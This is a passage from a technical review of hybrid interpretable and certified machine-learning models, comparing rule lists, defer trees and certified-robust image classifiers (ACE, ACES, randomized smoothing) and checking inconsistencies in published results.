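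### Two inconsistencies in the results

All these counts treat "misclassified zeros" as the approximators' false-positive rate. Brassart and Simon define it as the percentage of false positives for class 1, which leaves some doubt. As with the Diabetes tuning results, the global model's false-positive rate, which we can calculate from its recall and precision, sets an upper limit. Every result for sequential and separate training passes this test, allowing for rounding. Simultaneous training gives a different picture:

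| Dataset | Approximators | "Misclassified zeros" | False-positive rate, global model (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Adult | 3 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Compas | 1 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Compas | 3 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Titanic | 1 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Titanic | 3 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Diabetes | 1 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Diabetes | 3 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The Adult and Compas figures cannot be false-positive rates. Reading them as the share of the approximators' yeses that are wrong doesn't work for Adult either. With one approximator, simultaneous training finds 29% of the positives, or 145 of 500. If 58% of the approximator's yeses were wrong, it would have about 200 wrong yeses, but the global model makes only about 104. Averaging over 100 very different runs could explain the mismatch, but there are no results for individual runs to check this against.

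The global model's precision on Adult is also puzzling. It is 0.77 at p = 1.2 and 0.73 at p = 2, although a higher penalty should make a yes more reliable. In the count of 1,000 people, a precision of 0.77 means the main network adds 25 correct yeses and only one wrong one, which would be remarkable for cases the approximator left undecided. If 0.77 were the overall accuracy instead, the main network would add about 40 wrong yeses, and that figure would fit well with the accuracy of 0.78 at p = 2. The approximator's 545 decisions and the failures of simultaneous training on Adult and Compas would be the same in either case.

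### What could be verified and what was

Even for the 545 decisions, the coverage figures count what someone could verify if the approximators compile. Brassart and Simon write that their method allows formal verification of these decisions, but they report no verification on any of the four datasets. They give no compilation times and no sizes for the approximators or the resulting diagrams. They also don't name a property they checked or show a sufficient reason for any decision.

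Compilation is probably easy for Titanic and Compas, which have 16 and 18 yes/no features. Diabetes has 29 and Adult has 113, but the compiler timings stop at 25 inputs. Compilation is most doubtful for Adult, which also has the highest coverage figure. However, Brassart and Simon describe their approximators as very small, and an Adult approximator with only a few hidden neurons, or one that uses only a few of the features, might still compile quickly.

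It is also unclear whether Brassart and Simon measured recall and coverage before or after binarising the approximators, which can change some of their answers. If they measured before, the compiled approximators could differ in coverage and in the number of wrong yeses.

Gender would have been an obvious property to check on Adult, since it is Brassart and Simon's main example and the data has a feature for sex. A designer could guarantee that an approximator ignores that feature by leaving it out of the inputs, without a diagram. But neither the proof nor the omission would rule out a difference in treatment, because another feature, relationship, has "Husband" and "Wife" among its values. The proof changes only the entry for sex, so it compares a male husband with a female husband. An approximator could pass that test and still return yes for husbands and no for wives with the same education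 and job.

A decision diagram would be more useful for finding such a pattern. We could fix a person's other features, switch the relationship from "Husband" to "Wife" and the sex from male to female, and look for any combination in which the answer changes. Designers could run this search over every possible input, which no test set covers. Brassart and Simon would provide good evidence for the method if they reported the result of such a search on a compiled Adult approximator, along with the size of the diagram and the time it took.

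### Stated limits and later work

Besides the restriction to yes decisions, Brassart and Simon acknowledge that binarisation can produce very many features, especially when the original data has continuous values such as age or income. They also don't know what kind of cases the approximators leave undecided. These could be unusual cases, inputs designed to fool the model, or people for whom the available facts don't settle the answer.

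On Compas, the new method, the large neural network and the random forest all get only about two thirds of the answers right. The remaining cases may be hard because the records lack the facts that determine whether someone reoffends, and a larger network couldn't fix that. If so, sending those cases to one would add little accuracy and give up the proof.

The method also can't yet be applied to a network that is already in use, because the approximators would take over some of its decisions without having learned to match it. Brassart and Simon want to address this by distillation, training the approximators to imitate an existing network. Anyone reporting relative coverage would then also need to report how often the approximators disagree with the network.

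They presented the paper at a workshop in Bologna in October 2025. CEUR Workshop Proceedings published the workshop's papers in January 2026 as *Proceedings of the 3rd Workshop on Fairness and Bias in AI*. As of June 2026, Simon's publication list included an earlier French version of the work, from another 2025 workshop, but no later paper with Brassart.

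## Rule lists that pass the remaining cases to a black box

Brassart and Simon's approximators have to go through a compiler before anyone can prove anything about them. Other methods, including Wang's partial substitute, avoid this step by using short written rules instead of small networks and leaving the remaining cases to a black box. Researchers call this combination a hybrid model. The rules can output yes or no, so unlike the approximators, they can cover refusals as well as approvals.

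### Adding rules to a finished black box

Wang and Lin (2021), in *Hybrid Predictive Models*, start with a black box that someone has already trained and add rules that take over some of its decisions. A bank's version might look like this:

1. Approve anyone with collateral and a clean record.
2. Otherwise, refuse anyone with no collateral and no steady income.
3. Otherwise, use the black box's answer.

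The preprint of this work, *Hybrid Predictive Model*, combines accuracy, simplicity and transparency (the share of all cases that the rules decide) in one number, which training tries to make as low as possible:

error + α₁ × (number of conditions in the rules) − α₂ × transparency

The error is the share of wrong answers from the rules and the black box together. The designer chooses α₁, which sets the penalty for longer rules, and α₂, which sets the reward for covering more cases. With α₁ = 0.01 and α₂ = 0.1, a new rule with two conditions adds a penalty of 0.02, and if it takes 30% of all cases from the black box, it adds a reward of 0.03. The rule is therefore worth adding as long as it raises the error by less than one percentage point.

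There are too many possible sets of rules to try them all, so the training algorithm searches at random. It starts with no rules and repeatedly adds or removes one. It sometimes keeps a change that makes the number worse, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre set, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

One of the resulting models for the Adult data uses AdaBoost, a black box that adds up the votes of many decision trees. The model has only two rules, and both predict an income below $50,000:

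- The person has no capital gains or losses, at most 13 years of education, no Bachelor's degree, and a job outside tech support.
- The person is 41 or younger, has no capital gains, works fewer than 40 hours a week, and is not married to a civilian.

These rules decide 71.6% of the test cases. The hybrid model classifies 85.0% of all cases correctly, compared with 85.6% for AdaBoost alone. However, every prediction of a high income comes from AdaBoost, so Brassart and Simon's relative coverage, which counts only correct yes answers, would be zero for this model.

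How much the rules reduce accuracy depends on the data. For a survey of young people's exposure to violence, two rules with seven conditions in total cover 80% of cases, and the hybrid model predicts delinquency with 90.6% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for its black box. But when the task is to predict whether a driver will accept a coupon, accuracy falls steadily as transparency rises. The best black box reaches 77.4% accuracy, and the best fully interpretable model reaches 67.8%.

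### An exact search with a minimum transparency

A random search can give a different result each time it runs. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, trained hybrid rule sets repeatedly with the same settings and got very different levels of transparency. On the Adult dataset, transparency also jumped from 0 to about 50% when the reward for it reached roughly 0.01, so a designer who wanted 30% would have had trouble getting it.

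HybridCORELS lets the designer set a minimum transparency. It produces a rule list, an ordered set of rules in which the first rule that matches a case decides it. The method builds on CORELS, which finds the best rule list without examining every list. CORELS scores a list by its error rate plus a penalty λ for each rule, and builds longer lists by adding one rule at a time to shorter ones.

Suppose there are 1,000 training cases and λ is 0.01. The best list so far has three rules and 17% errors, so its score is 0.20. The algorithm then reaches a list of two rules that make 160 errors. Among the cases these rules leave undecided, at least 20 more errors are unavoidable, because some people have identical features but different outcomes. Adding rules can't undo any of these 180 errors, and any longer list has at least three rules, so its score is at least 0.18 + 0.03 = 0.21. That is worse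 than 0.20, so the algorithm can skip every list that begins with these two rules.

HybridCORELS adds one check to this search, accepting a list only if it covers the required share of the training cases. If the search finishes, the result is provably the best list that meets this requirement, judged on the training data and among lists built from a fixed collection of candidate rules. The experiments used at most 300 candidate rules, each with one or two conditions, and limited each search to one hour of computing. A search that stops early does not prove that its list is the best.

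### Training the rules before or after the black box

HybridCORELS has two versions, which train the parts in opposite orders. If the black box comes first, its answers are known when the search for rules begins. The score then includes the actual errors of both parts:

(errors of the rules + errors of the black box on the other cases) / (number of cases) + λ × (number of rules)

When the black box is trained first, the search can choose rules that correct its mistakes. This order is also natural for an organization that already has a model in use.

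If the rules are learned first, the black box has no errors to count yet, so the search for rules assumes that it will make only unavoidable ones. The search therefore tends to leave difficult cases to the black box. The black box then trains on all the data, with more weight on the cases that the rules left. At the setting used for the main comparison, an error on one of those cases counts about 2.7 times as much as an error elsewhere. In tests with AdaBoost, the extra weight improved the black box's accuracy on those cases by up to 2.27 percentage points, but the weighting can't correct a wrong rule.

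### Is there a best level of transparency?

Ferry and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect that an intermediate transparency may work best. Suppose that some hybrid model gets every possible case right, and that we know in advance which cases its rules decide. Let C be the transparency, M the number of training cases, S the number of possible simple models, and B the number of possible black boxes. The theorem limits the probability that a hybrid model with no training errors has a true error rate above ε. Apart from terms that matter only when C is close to 0 or 1, the limit is

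B((1 − C)e^(−ε) + C)^M + S(Ce^(−ε) + 1 − C)^M.

The part with B grows as C rises, because fewer training cases are left for the black box to learn from. The part with S shrinks, because the rules have more. The total is lowest somewhere in between. For small ε, it follows from the formula that the best transparency is about

C = ½ − ln(B/S) / (2εM).

A more complex black box therefore lowers the best transparency, and more data raises it. Both effects match the curves Ferry and colleagues plotted. In their example, S is about 3 × 10¹⁸, B is 100 times larger, and M is 5,000. For ε = 0.02, the best transparency is 48%, and the limit on the probability of failure is about 1.5%. At 70% transparency, the limit is far above 1 and so gives no guarantee.

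This is weak evidence that a best level exists. Ferry and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is loose, and a standard argument gives a tighter one under the same assumptions. Counting all S × B combinations of a simple model and a black box gives a limit of SBe^(−εM), which doesn't depend on C. In the example, that is about 0.004% instead of 1.5%. The best level may therefore appear only because the proof treats the two parts separately, so experiments are a better guide.

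### What HybridCORELS achieved

The main experiment used Compas, Adult, and census records of 203,358 people in Texas, where the task was to predict employment. The researchers tried three types of black box and averaged the results over five random splits of the data. On Adult and the employment data, *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* reports transparency of about 70% with the same accuracy as the black box alone.

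On Compas, the version that trains the rules first was often more accurate at intermediate transparency than the black box. One example has three rules based on age and prior crimes, covers 42.7% of cases, and is 68.1% accurate. This fits the theory, though simple rules can also reduce overfitting for reasons unrelated to the formula.

For the employment data, the paper shows one model from each method, all using AdaBoost and the same data split. Companion rule lists, a 2020 method that also relies on random search, let the user choose how many rules to apply before passing the remaining cases to the black box.

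| Method | Rules | Transparency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid rule set | 2 | 64.3% | 72.8% |
| Companion rule list | 5 | 75.8% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS, rules first | 6 | 70.1% | 74.0% |
| HybridCORELS, black box first | 4 | 73.0% | 73.7% |

The last three are nearly tied, so on this example the exact search mainly offers control over transparency rather than higher accuracy. The four-rule list is short enough to give in full:

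1. If the person is older and female, predict "not employed".
2. Otherwise, if the person is a husband or wife with no disability, predict "employed".
3. Otherwise, if the person is older and native, predict "not employed".
4. Otherwise, if the person is the household's reference person and has no disability, predict "employed".
5. Otherwise, use AdaBoost.

We can find a biased decision in this list just by reading it. An older wife with no disability meets the conditions of rule 1, which predicts "not employed". An older husband with otherwise the same record doesn't meet them, and rule 2 predicts "employed". Husbands and wives share a single category in this data, so the two records differ only in sex.

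### A faster search with a guarantee

An exact search can take a very long time. *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy* (Frost, Lipton and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a greedy algorithm, which picks the best next rule without looking further ahead. The paper proves a limit on how far the resulting list can fall short of the best one.

At each step, the algorithm counts how many of the training cases not yet covered by a chosen rule each candidate rule would cover, and how many of those it would get wrong. Among the rules that would cover enough cases, it picks the one with the fewest mistakes per covered case. It then sets aside the cases this rule covers and repeats until the rules cover a chosen share of the data, and the black box decides the rest.

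Suppose the minimum is 50 cases. One rule would cover 200 cases with 6 mistakes (3%), another 60 cases with 1 mistake (1.7%), and another 20 cases with no mistakes. The algorithm picks the rule that covers 60 cases. Without the minimum, it could fill the list with rules that each fit a few training cases perfectly but fail on new ones.

Suppose some list of k rules covers a share c of the training cases and is wrong on a share b of the cases it covers. The theorem guarantees that, with the right settings, the algorithm finds a list with at most 4k rules, coverage of at least c/2, and a mistake rate of at most 4b.

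To illustrate the proof, suppose there are 10,000 training cases and an unknown list of four rules covers 8,000 of them with 160 mistakes, or 2%. Under the theorem's settings, the algorithm ignores rules that would cover fewer than 500 new cases and stops once it has covered 4,000.

Until the algorithm stops, it has covered fewer than 4,000 cases, so more than 4,000 of the unknown list's 8,000 cases are available. Each belongs to one of that list's four rules. Rules with fewer than 500 available cases account for fewer than 2,000 in total, so the larger rules have more than 2,000. Those larger rules make at most 160 mistakes in total, so at least one of them is wrong on at most 8% of its available cases. The algorithm picks the best rule it can find, so each rule it adds is wrong on at most 8% of the cases it newly covers.

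Each new rule also covers at least 500 cases, so the algorithm reaches 4,000 cases after at most eight rules. The proof therefore gives a bound of 2k rules, which is slightly stronger than the theorem's 4k.

For any α and β with 0 < α < β < 1, the list has at most k/α rules, coverage of at least (1 − β)c, and a mistake rate of at most b/(β − α). For example, with α = ¼ and β = ¾, the mistake rate is at most 2b, but the guaranteed coverage falls to c/4.

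### The wider class of rules

The proof works only if the algorithm can choose from more rules than the unknown list uses. Suppose that list first refuses anyone with a fraud record and then approves anyone with a steady income. The approval rule is accurate there because the list has already refused the applicants with fraud records. On its own, the rule "steady income" would also approve some applicants with fraud records, so the algorithm needs "steady income and no fraud record" as a candidate.

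In general, the candidates must include combinations of up to k of the original rules, any of which may be negated. With 300 original rules and k = 4, there are more than five billion combinations. The algorithm is therefore fast only if k is small or the designer restricts the candidates.

The settings also depend on k and c, which designers don't know in advance. In their experiments, Frost and colleagues allowed at most three conditions per rule and chose the settings by testing several on held-out data. The theorem is a good reason to expect the method to work, but it doesn't directly guarantee their results.

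The first result also concerns the training data, but a second covers new cases. For a list of eight rules, chosen from 300 candidates and covering at least 40% of the training cases, the formula requires about three million training cases to ensure, with 95% confidence, that the coverage and mistake rate on new cases are within five percentage points of their training values. Testing the finished list on a few thousand separate cases would give similar assurance.

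### Results on thirteen datasets

Frost and colleagues tested their method on 13 datasets, with ten random splits of each. On average, the rules covered 68.6% of the test cases (median 80.1%). They reported a mean accuracy loss of 0.002, although the rounded figures for the individual datasets average about 0.003.

| Dataset | Rules | Coverage | Accuracy, hybrid model | Accuracy, black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
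| Heart | 1 | 12.4% | 0.819 | 0.821 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 26.5% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Diabetes | 4 | 62.6% | 0.756 | 0.759 |
| Adult | 21 | 89.6% | 0.835 | 0.840 |
| Spambase | 20 | 90.6% | 0.944 | 0.956 |
| Compas | 15 | 99.9% | 0.666 | 0.668 |

The losses are small partly because, for each dataset, the researchers used the longest list whose validation error was at most 0.005 above the black box's. The number of cases the rules could cover within that limit is more informative.

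Coverage varied a lot, and task difficulty was only part of the reason. Heart has 270 patients, which leaves little data for finding reliable rules. Mushroom is an easy task. A decision tree with 15 leaves classified every test case correctly, and the best "black box" for it was a decision tree. The rule list probably covered so little of Mushroom because the chosen settings excluded any rule that applied to less than 20% of the data. Low coverage is therefore weak evidence that the remaining cases need a complex model.

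On Compas, the rules decided almost all cases and were about as accurate as the black box, which suggests that a designer could drop the black box.

The researchers also tried decision trees that pass the cases in their least accurate leaves to the black box. The rule lists did better on seven datasets and the trees on four, with similar results on the other two. On Adult, the tree had slightly higher coverage (90.4%) and accuracy (0.837), but it needed 151 rules, compared with 21 for the rule list.

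### When a rule is a sufficient reason

Some hybrid models use a separate program, called a gate, to send each case either to the interpretable model or to the black box. This can make a rule useless as an explanation. Suppose a bank tells an applicant, "We refused you because your income is below $20,000." Another applicant with an even lower income might be sent to the black box and get a loan. Both meet the condition but only one is refused, so the condition is not a sufficient reason. As with Brassart and Simon's router, a sufficient reason would also have to include why the gate sent the first applicant to the rules. If the gate is a neural network, that may be as hard to find as an explanation of the black box.

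A rule list avoids the problem because its own conditions serve as the gate, and no other program can send a matching case elsewhere. Frost and colleagues classify HybridCORELS as lacking this property, but its rule list also determines which cases go to the black box, so the same argument applies.

The order of the rules still matters, because a rule decides a case only if no earlier rule has. The full reason for a decision therefore consists of the rule's own conditions and the fact that the earlier rules didn't apply. In the employment example, "reference person with no disability" is not enough for a prediction of "employed", because an older woman who fits that description gets "not employed" from rule 1. The reason must also exclude rule 1, for instance by adding that the person is not older, which excludes rule 3 as well. Rule 2 makes no difference, since it gives the same answer as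 rule 4. The complete reason is "reference person, no disability, not older". This is still short, but the reason for a case decided by the last of Adult's 21 rules could be much longer.

Explanations become simpler if all the rules give the same answer. If every rule leads to a refusal, an applicant who matches any of them is refused, whatever order the rules are in. Each rule is then a sufficient reason, and an applicant who matches three rules has three separate reasons. The two rules for low incomes in the Adult example work this way, and so does Brassart and Simon's maximum, for approvals. Frost and colleagues recommend this form for decisions where only rejected people need an explanation. But the black box can also refuse people, and the bank would still have no reason to give them.

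### What we can check by reading

We can read a short rule list without compiling it first. We can see which features it uses, find the rule behind a decision, and work out which other people would get the same decision. For a longer list, a computer can search for contradictions or biased decisions, which is usually much easier than analyzing a neural network because the rules are already in logical form.

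Rule lists can also enforce some prohibitions for the entire hybrid model, which Brassart and Simon's maximum can't do. If the first rule refuses anyone under 18, the model never approves a minor, whatever the black box would output.

The rules give no such assurance for the cases they pass on. The black box may use gender even if no rule in the list does. A readable rule can still be wrong. On Adult, someone with no capital gains, no degree and an ordinary job may earn more than $50,000, and the rule will misclassify that person every time. Coverage can also differ between groups of people, and *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* adds a limit on that difference to HybridCORELS.

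### From lists to trees

*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to decision trees. It uses a sequence of small trees. Each leaf either gives an answer or passes the case to the next tree, and the last tree can pass it to a black box. Every leaf that gives an answer corresponds to one rule, so the sequence can also be written as a rule list. The reason for a decision by the second tree has to include the case's path through the first.

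Their tests compared the new method with hybrid rule sets, HybridCORELS and the algorithm of Frost and colleagues on 25 datasets. The new method came within two percentage points of XGBoost, a strong black box, on every dataset while sending it about 40% of cases. None of the older methods could do this without sending it most cases. On the Adult dataset, the new method sent at most 25% of cases to XGBoost and reached 86.7% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for XGBoost alone. A single small tree with no black box reached 86.0%, so using XGBoost could add only one percentage point on this dataset.

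Heile and colleagues also describe a problem that could affect any method that trains the black box first. The black box may have memorized some of its training cases, so it looks more accurate on them than it would be on new ones. A training algorithm that compares the black box with the simple model will then tend to give the black box those cases. In some tests, the black box's error rate on its share of new cases was more than ten times the simple model's error rate on the rest, partly because the black box gets the harder cases. Their remedy is to retrain the black box after each tree, with the most weight on the cases passed to it and on similar ones. Memorization may also help explain why, in the HybridCORELS experiments, mainly the version that trains the rules first outperformed the black box.

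In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) found that a much simpler approach works almost as well as more elaborate ones. They train an ordinary decision tree and then decide, for each leaf, whether to keep the tree's answer or pass the cases to the black box. Suppose a leaf contains 100 training cases, of which the tree gets 20 wrong and the black box gets 8 wrong, and the designer counts each case that loses its explanation as 0.1 errors. Passing the leaf to the black box then counts as 8 + 0.1 × 100 = 18 errors, which is fewer than the tree's 20, so the leaf is passed on.

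This method ignores the black box while growing the tree. The researchers compared it with two methods that take the black box into account from the start, one of which searches for the best possible tree. Over 15 datasets, the methods' average scores for accuracy across all levels of coverage ranged only from 84.8 to 85.4. The researchers also prove that, if the black box is equally accurate everywhere and the original tree is the best one without a black box, taking the black box into account can reduce the error by at most R(1 − 2R), where R is the original tree's error rate. This limit is eight percentage points for R = 10% and never exceeds 12.5. A larger gain is possible when the black box is good in some regions and poor in others, and the two methods that take it into account did perform better on artificial data of that kind.

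The same paper applies the method to photographs of 200 bird species. One network identifies 112 features that people can understand, and a decision tree then either uses them to name the species or passes the image to a black box. The tree covered 57% of the images, and the system was as accurate as an established design that uses a second neural network in place of the tree. For the images the tree covered, the path through it is a sufficient reason, but only in terms of the features that the first network output. That network remains a black box, and the tree does not prove that the network identified the features correctly.

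## Choosing for each image between a certified and an accurate network

Rules such as "approve anyone with collateral and a clean record" need features that are meaningful on their own, unlike the individual pixels of a photograph. For image classifiers, researchers usually try to prove the narrower claim that no small change to a given image can alter the network's answer. Networks that allow such proofs tend to be less accurate than the best image classifiers, so some systems combine a network of each kind and choose between them for every image, which means the proof must also cover that choice.

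### Certified robustness and certified accuracy

Let F(x) be the class that a network F assigns to an image x. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, call F locally robust at x, up to a distance ε, if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

A certificate proves that a network's answer for a particular image is stable, but not that it is correct, so wrong answers can have certificates too. Certified accuracy is the share of all test images that are both correctly classified and certified. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly, and we have certificates for 45 of those and for 5 of the 20 it gets wrong. Its accuracy is 80%, its certified accuracy is 45%, and the certificates cover 50% of its decisions.

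One way to measure the distance is by the largest change to any single color value. At a distance of 2/255, each value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may change by up to two steps. Another measure is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, with color values running from 0 to 1. A Euclidean distance of 1.0 is enough to change one color value of one pixel from zero to its maximum. Spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same distance changes each of the 150,528 values by about two thirds of a step on the 0 to 255 scale, which nobody would notice. Certified accuracies are comparable only if they use the same distance and the same way of measuring it.

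### Why the selector needs a certificate

Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, introduced a system called ACE, which has three parts: a small certified network C, a large accurate network M, and a selector S that outputs 1 or 0 for each image. The system's answer is

y(x) = S(x) · C(x) + (1 − S(x)) · M(x),

so it is C's class if S(x) = 1 and M's class if S(x) = 0. This is the same design as the router that Brassart and Simon are investigating.

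Suppose the certified network classifies a photograph as a stop sign, and we have proved that it does so for every image within a distance of 1.0. This proof is not enough for the whole system:

1. The selector sends the original photograph to the certified network, and the system outputs "stop sign".
2. Someone changes the photograph by a distance of 0.6.
3. The change is enough to make the selector output 0, so the altered photograph goes to the accurate network.
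4. We have no proof about the accurate network, and it may output "speed limit".

The certified network would still have classified the altered photograph correctly, but the system didn't use it. To rule this out, we have to prove that the selector also outputs 1 for every image within the distance. The term with M is then zero for all those images, so the system uses only the certified network. If the proof for the selector holds only up to a distance of 0.4, so does the certificate for the whole system.

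If the accurate network also had a certificate for "stop sign", the selector's choice would make no difference. The researchers' published code, eth-sri's *ACE*, tries to certify the accurate network by default, but they recommend turning this off because certifying that network is usually neither feasible nor successful.

Brassart and Simon's maximum needs no proof about a selector, because the main network can't change an approximator's yes to a no. However, it can guarantee only yes answers, while ACE can certify any class.

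On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, ACE reached 90.1% accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy at a distance of 2/255. Mangal and colleagues list a single certified network from 2018 with 67.7% accuracy and 52.7% certified accuracy at the same distance. ACE was far more accurate on ordinary images but had certificates for fewer of its correct answers.

### Letting the certificates choose

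Instead of using a selector, a cascade tries several certified networks in order and uses the first one that has a certificate for the image. Several researchers had reported certified accuracies for cascades before Mangal and colleagues proved that a cascade's certificates can be false even if every network's own certificates are correct.

Their counterexample uses two networks and two nearby images. For the first image, network 1 has no certificate, so the cascade moves on to network 2, which has a certificate for "cat". For the second image, network 1 has a certificate for "dog", so the cascade stops there. Each certificate is correct for its own network, but the cascade's answer changes from "cat" to "dog" within the distance that the "cat" certificate should cover. The earlier certified accuracies for cascades are therefore invalid.

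Mangal and colleagues propose having the networks vote instead. The result is certified if the certified votes for the winning class outnumber the certified votes for any other class plus all uncertified votes. In a hypothetical example, three networks that each have 50% certified accuracy reach 75% by voting, but the researchers found such gains hard to achieve on realistic data.

### Certificates from random noise

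ACE relies on methods that calculate what a network can output for a whole region of images, and these work poorly on large networks. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) introduces a version called ACES that uses randomized smoothing instead. This technique makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every color value in each copy, classifies the copies, and outputs the most common class. The noise follows a bell curve whose standard deviation, σ, is called the noise level.

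Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network classifies 97.7% of all possible noisy copies as a stop sign. If someone changes the image by a distance r, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by r, but for small r the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In the worst case, the change lowers the share of stop signs from Φ(z) to Φ(z − r/σ). Here 97.7% is Φ(2), so a change of 0.5 can lower the share to Φ(1), or 84%, and a change of 1.0 can lower it to Φ(0), or 50%. For any smaller change, "stop sign" keeps its majority. In general, if p is the share of the most common class and is above one half, the answer is stable up to a distance of

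R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Researchers call R the certified radius. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so ACES estimates it from 100,000 noisy copies of the image and uses a lower limit for p. The certificate is therefore a statistical guarantee rather than a logical proof, with at most a 0.1% chance of error for each image. Because the sample is finite, the lower limit stays slightly below 1 even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, so the radius can't exceed about 1.9 at σ = 0.5.

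The certificate applies to the majority vote, so the decision must also come from that vote. This lowers accuracy, because the network has to recognize noisy images. In tests on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best versions of a smoothed ResNet-50 (a standard image network) were about 69% accurate at a noise level of 0.25, 60% at 0.5 and 47% at 1.0. EfficientNet-B7, a larger network that classified the images without noise, was 83.4% accurate.

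### How ACES chooses

The selector in ACES uses the entropy of the certified network's output, which measures how evenly the network spreads probability over the classes. Entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability and 1 if every class has an equal share. The selector sends an image to the certified network if the entropy is at most a threshold θ, and to the accurate network otherwise. At θ = 1, every image goes to the certified network.

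ACES also uses a vote to certify this choice. It calculates the entropy for each noisy copy and counts the copies whose entropy is below the threshold. Suppose that, at σ = 0.5, at least 97.7% of copies get the class "stop sign" and at least 84% have an entropy below the threshold. The radius is then 1.0 for the class and 0.5 for the choice of network, so the whole system has a radius of 0.5.

If the vote clearly favors the accurate network, ACES uses that network's answer without a certificate. If the vote is too close to settle, ACES answers only when both networks agree on the class.

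Horváth and colleagues also report a certified selection rate. At radius r, this is the share of all test images for which the selector provably keeps choosing the certified network within a distance of r. The best-known result comes from a ResNet-50 with a noise level of 0.5, paired with EfficientNet-B7:

| Threshold θ | Accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 | Selection rate at radius 0 | Selection rate at radius 1.0 |
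|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 28.2% | 45.0% | 31.8% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 35.8% | 63.8% | 47.8% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 39.2% | 78.0% | 62.8% |
| 1.0 | 57.2% | 42.2% | 100% | 100% |

At θ = 0.1, the system is 3.4 points less accurate than EfficientNet-B7 alone, but it gains certificates at radius 1.0 for correct answers on 28.2% of all images. That is 141 of the 500 test images, and a different sample could easily move the percentage by a few points.

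The selection rate is close to coverage as defined in the other approaches, but it can be too high because it counts images for which the choice of network is certified even if the class is not. In the last row, the selector always chooses the certified network, so the selection rate is 100%, but only 42.2% of the images have a correct and certified answer. For θ = 0.1, the true coverage, meaning the share of all decisions with a certificate, is between 28.2% and 31.8% at radius 1.0. This is because the selector has a certificate at that radius for 159 images, and 141 of these also have a correct, certified class. At least 89% of the covered decisions are therefore right.

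### A higher noise level

The same paper gives results for a ResNet-50 with a noise level of 1.0 and a simpler training method, again on ImageNet and paired with EfficientNet-B7:

| Threshold θ | Accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 | Selection rate at radius 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 83.0% | 11.8% | 19.8% |
| 0.20 | 80.6% | 18.2% | 34.2% |
| 0.30 | 75.8% | 23.6% | 48.0% |

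At the first step, the selector sends about a fifth of the images to the certified network, and the system gets only two more of the 500 images wrong. Sending another 14% lowers accuracy by 2.4 points, and the next 14% lowers it by 4.8 points. We would expect this if entropy is a good guide to which images the certified network can handle, because the selector would then send the easiest ones first.

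At about 80% accuracy, this system has a certified accuracy of 18.2% at radius 1.0, compared with 28.2% in the first table. The higher noise level is useful for larger radii. With θ = 0.20, 7.4% of all images have a correct, certified answer at radius 3.0, while a noise level of 0.5 can't certify any image even at radius 2.0.

### Certified accuracy since ACES

By the end of 2025, smoothed classifiers had become much more accurate. In the newer systems, a diffusion model (the type of network behind many image generators) removes most of the noise from each copy before a strong classifier identifies the object. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) report results for this approach on ImageNet and add their own selector.

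Their selector chooses a noise level for each image instead of choosing between a certified and an uncertified network. They prove that smoothing remains valid if the chosen noise level is the same for every image within the certified distance. A second smoothed network makes and certifies this choice. As in ACES, the final radius is the smaller of the two radii, and the chances of error add up. They also checked their proofs by computer in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs.

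The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet at several radii. At radius 0, it is close to ordinary accuracy.

| System | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ResNet-50 alone (2022), noise 0.5 | 55.4% | 48.8% | 42.2% | 34.6% | 0% |
| ACES (2022), noise 0.5, θ = 0.1 | 80.0% | 32.6% | 28.2% | 23.0% | 0% |
| Diffusion model and classifier, noise 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
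| Diffusion model and classifier, noise 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Dual smoothing, noise 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

At a noise level of 0.5, the newer system is 19 points better than the smoothed ResNet-50 at radius 0 and 10 points better at radius 1.0, but about the same at 1.5. The newer tests used only 10,000 noisy copies per image, which makes certificates near a radius of 1.5 harder to get.

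The results from 2022 are therefore no longer a good measure of how much accuracy is lost through certification. With θ = 0.2, ACES was 75.4% accurate and had 35.8% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. The newer system has 52.4% certified accuracy at that radius and is nearly as accurate overall, without any uncertified network. A selector like the one in ACES could still help a designer who needs more than about 75% accuracy. It would probably do better with the newer certified system than with a ResNet-50, but Sun and colleagues do not test that combination.

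Choosing the noise level for each image brings a smaller benefit here. A fixed level of 0.5 does slightly better up to radius 1.5, but the selector also allows some certificates at radius 2.0. On CIFAR-10, choosing the level for each image raised the time per image from 14 to 23 seconds.

The certified part of these systems is also no longer small. On ImageNet, the diffusion model has 552 million parameters and the classifier has 305 million. Randomized smoothing works on networks of this size because it only requires running them. For the same reason, it can't be used to check the broader properties that a decision diagram can, such as whether a feature ever affects the decision.

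### Predicting the radius in one pass
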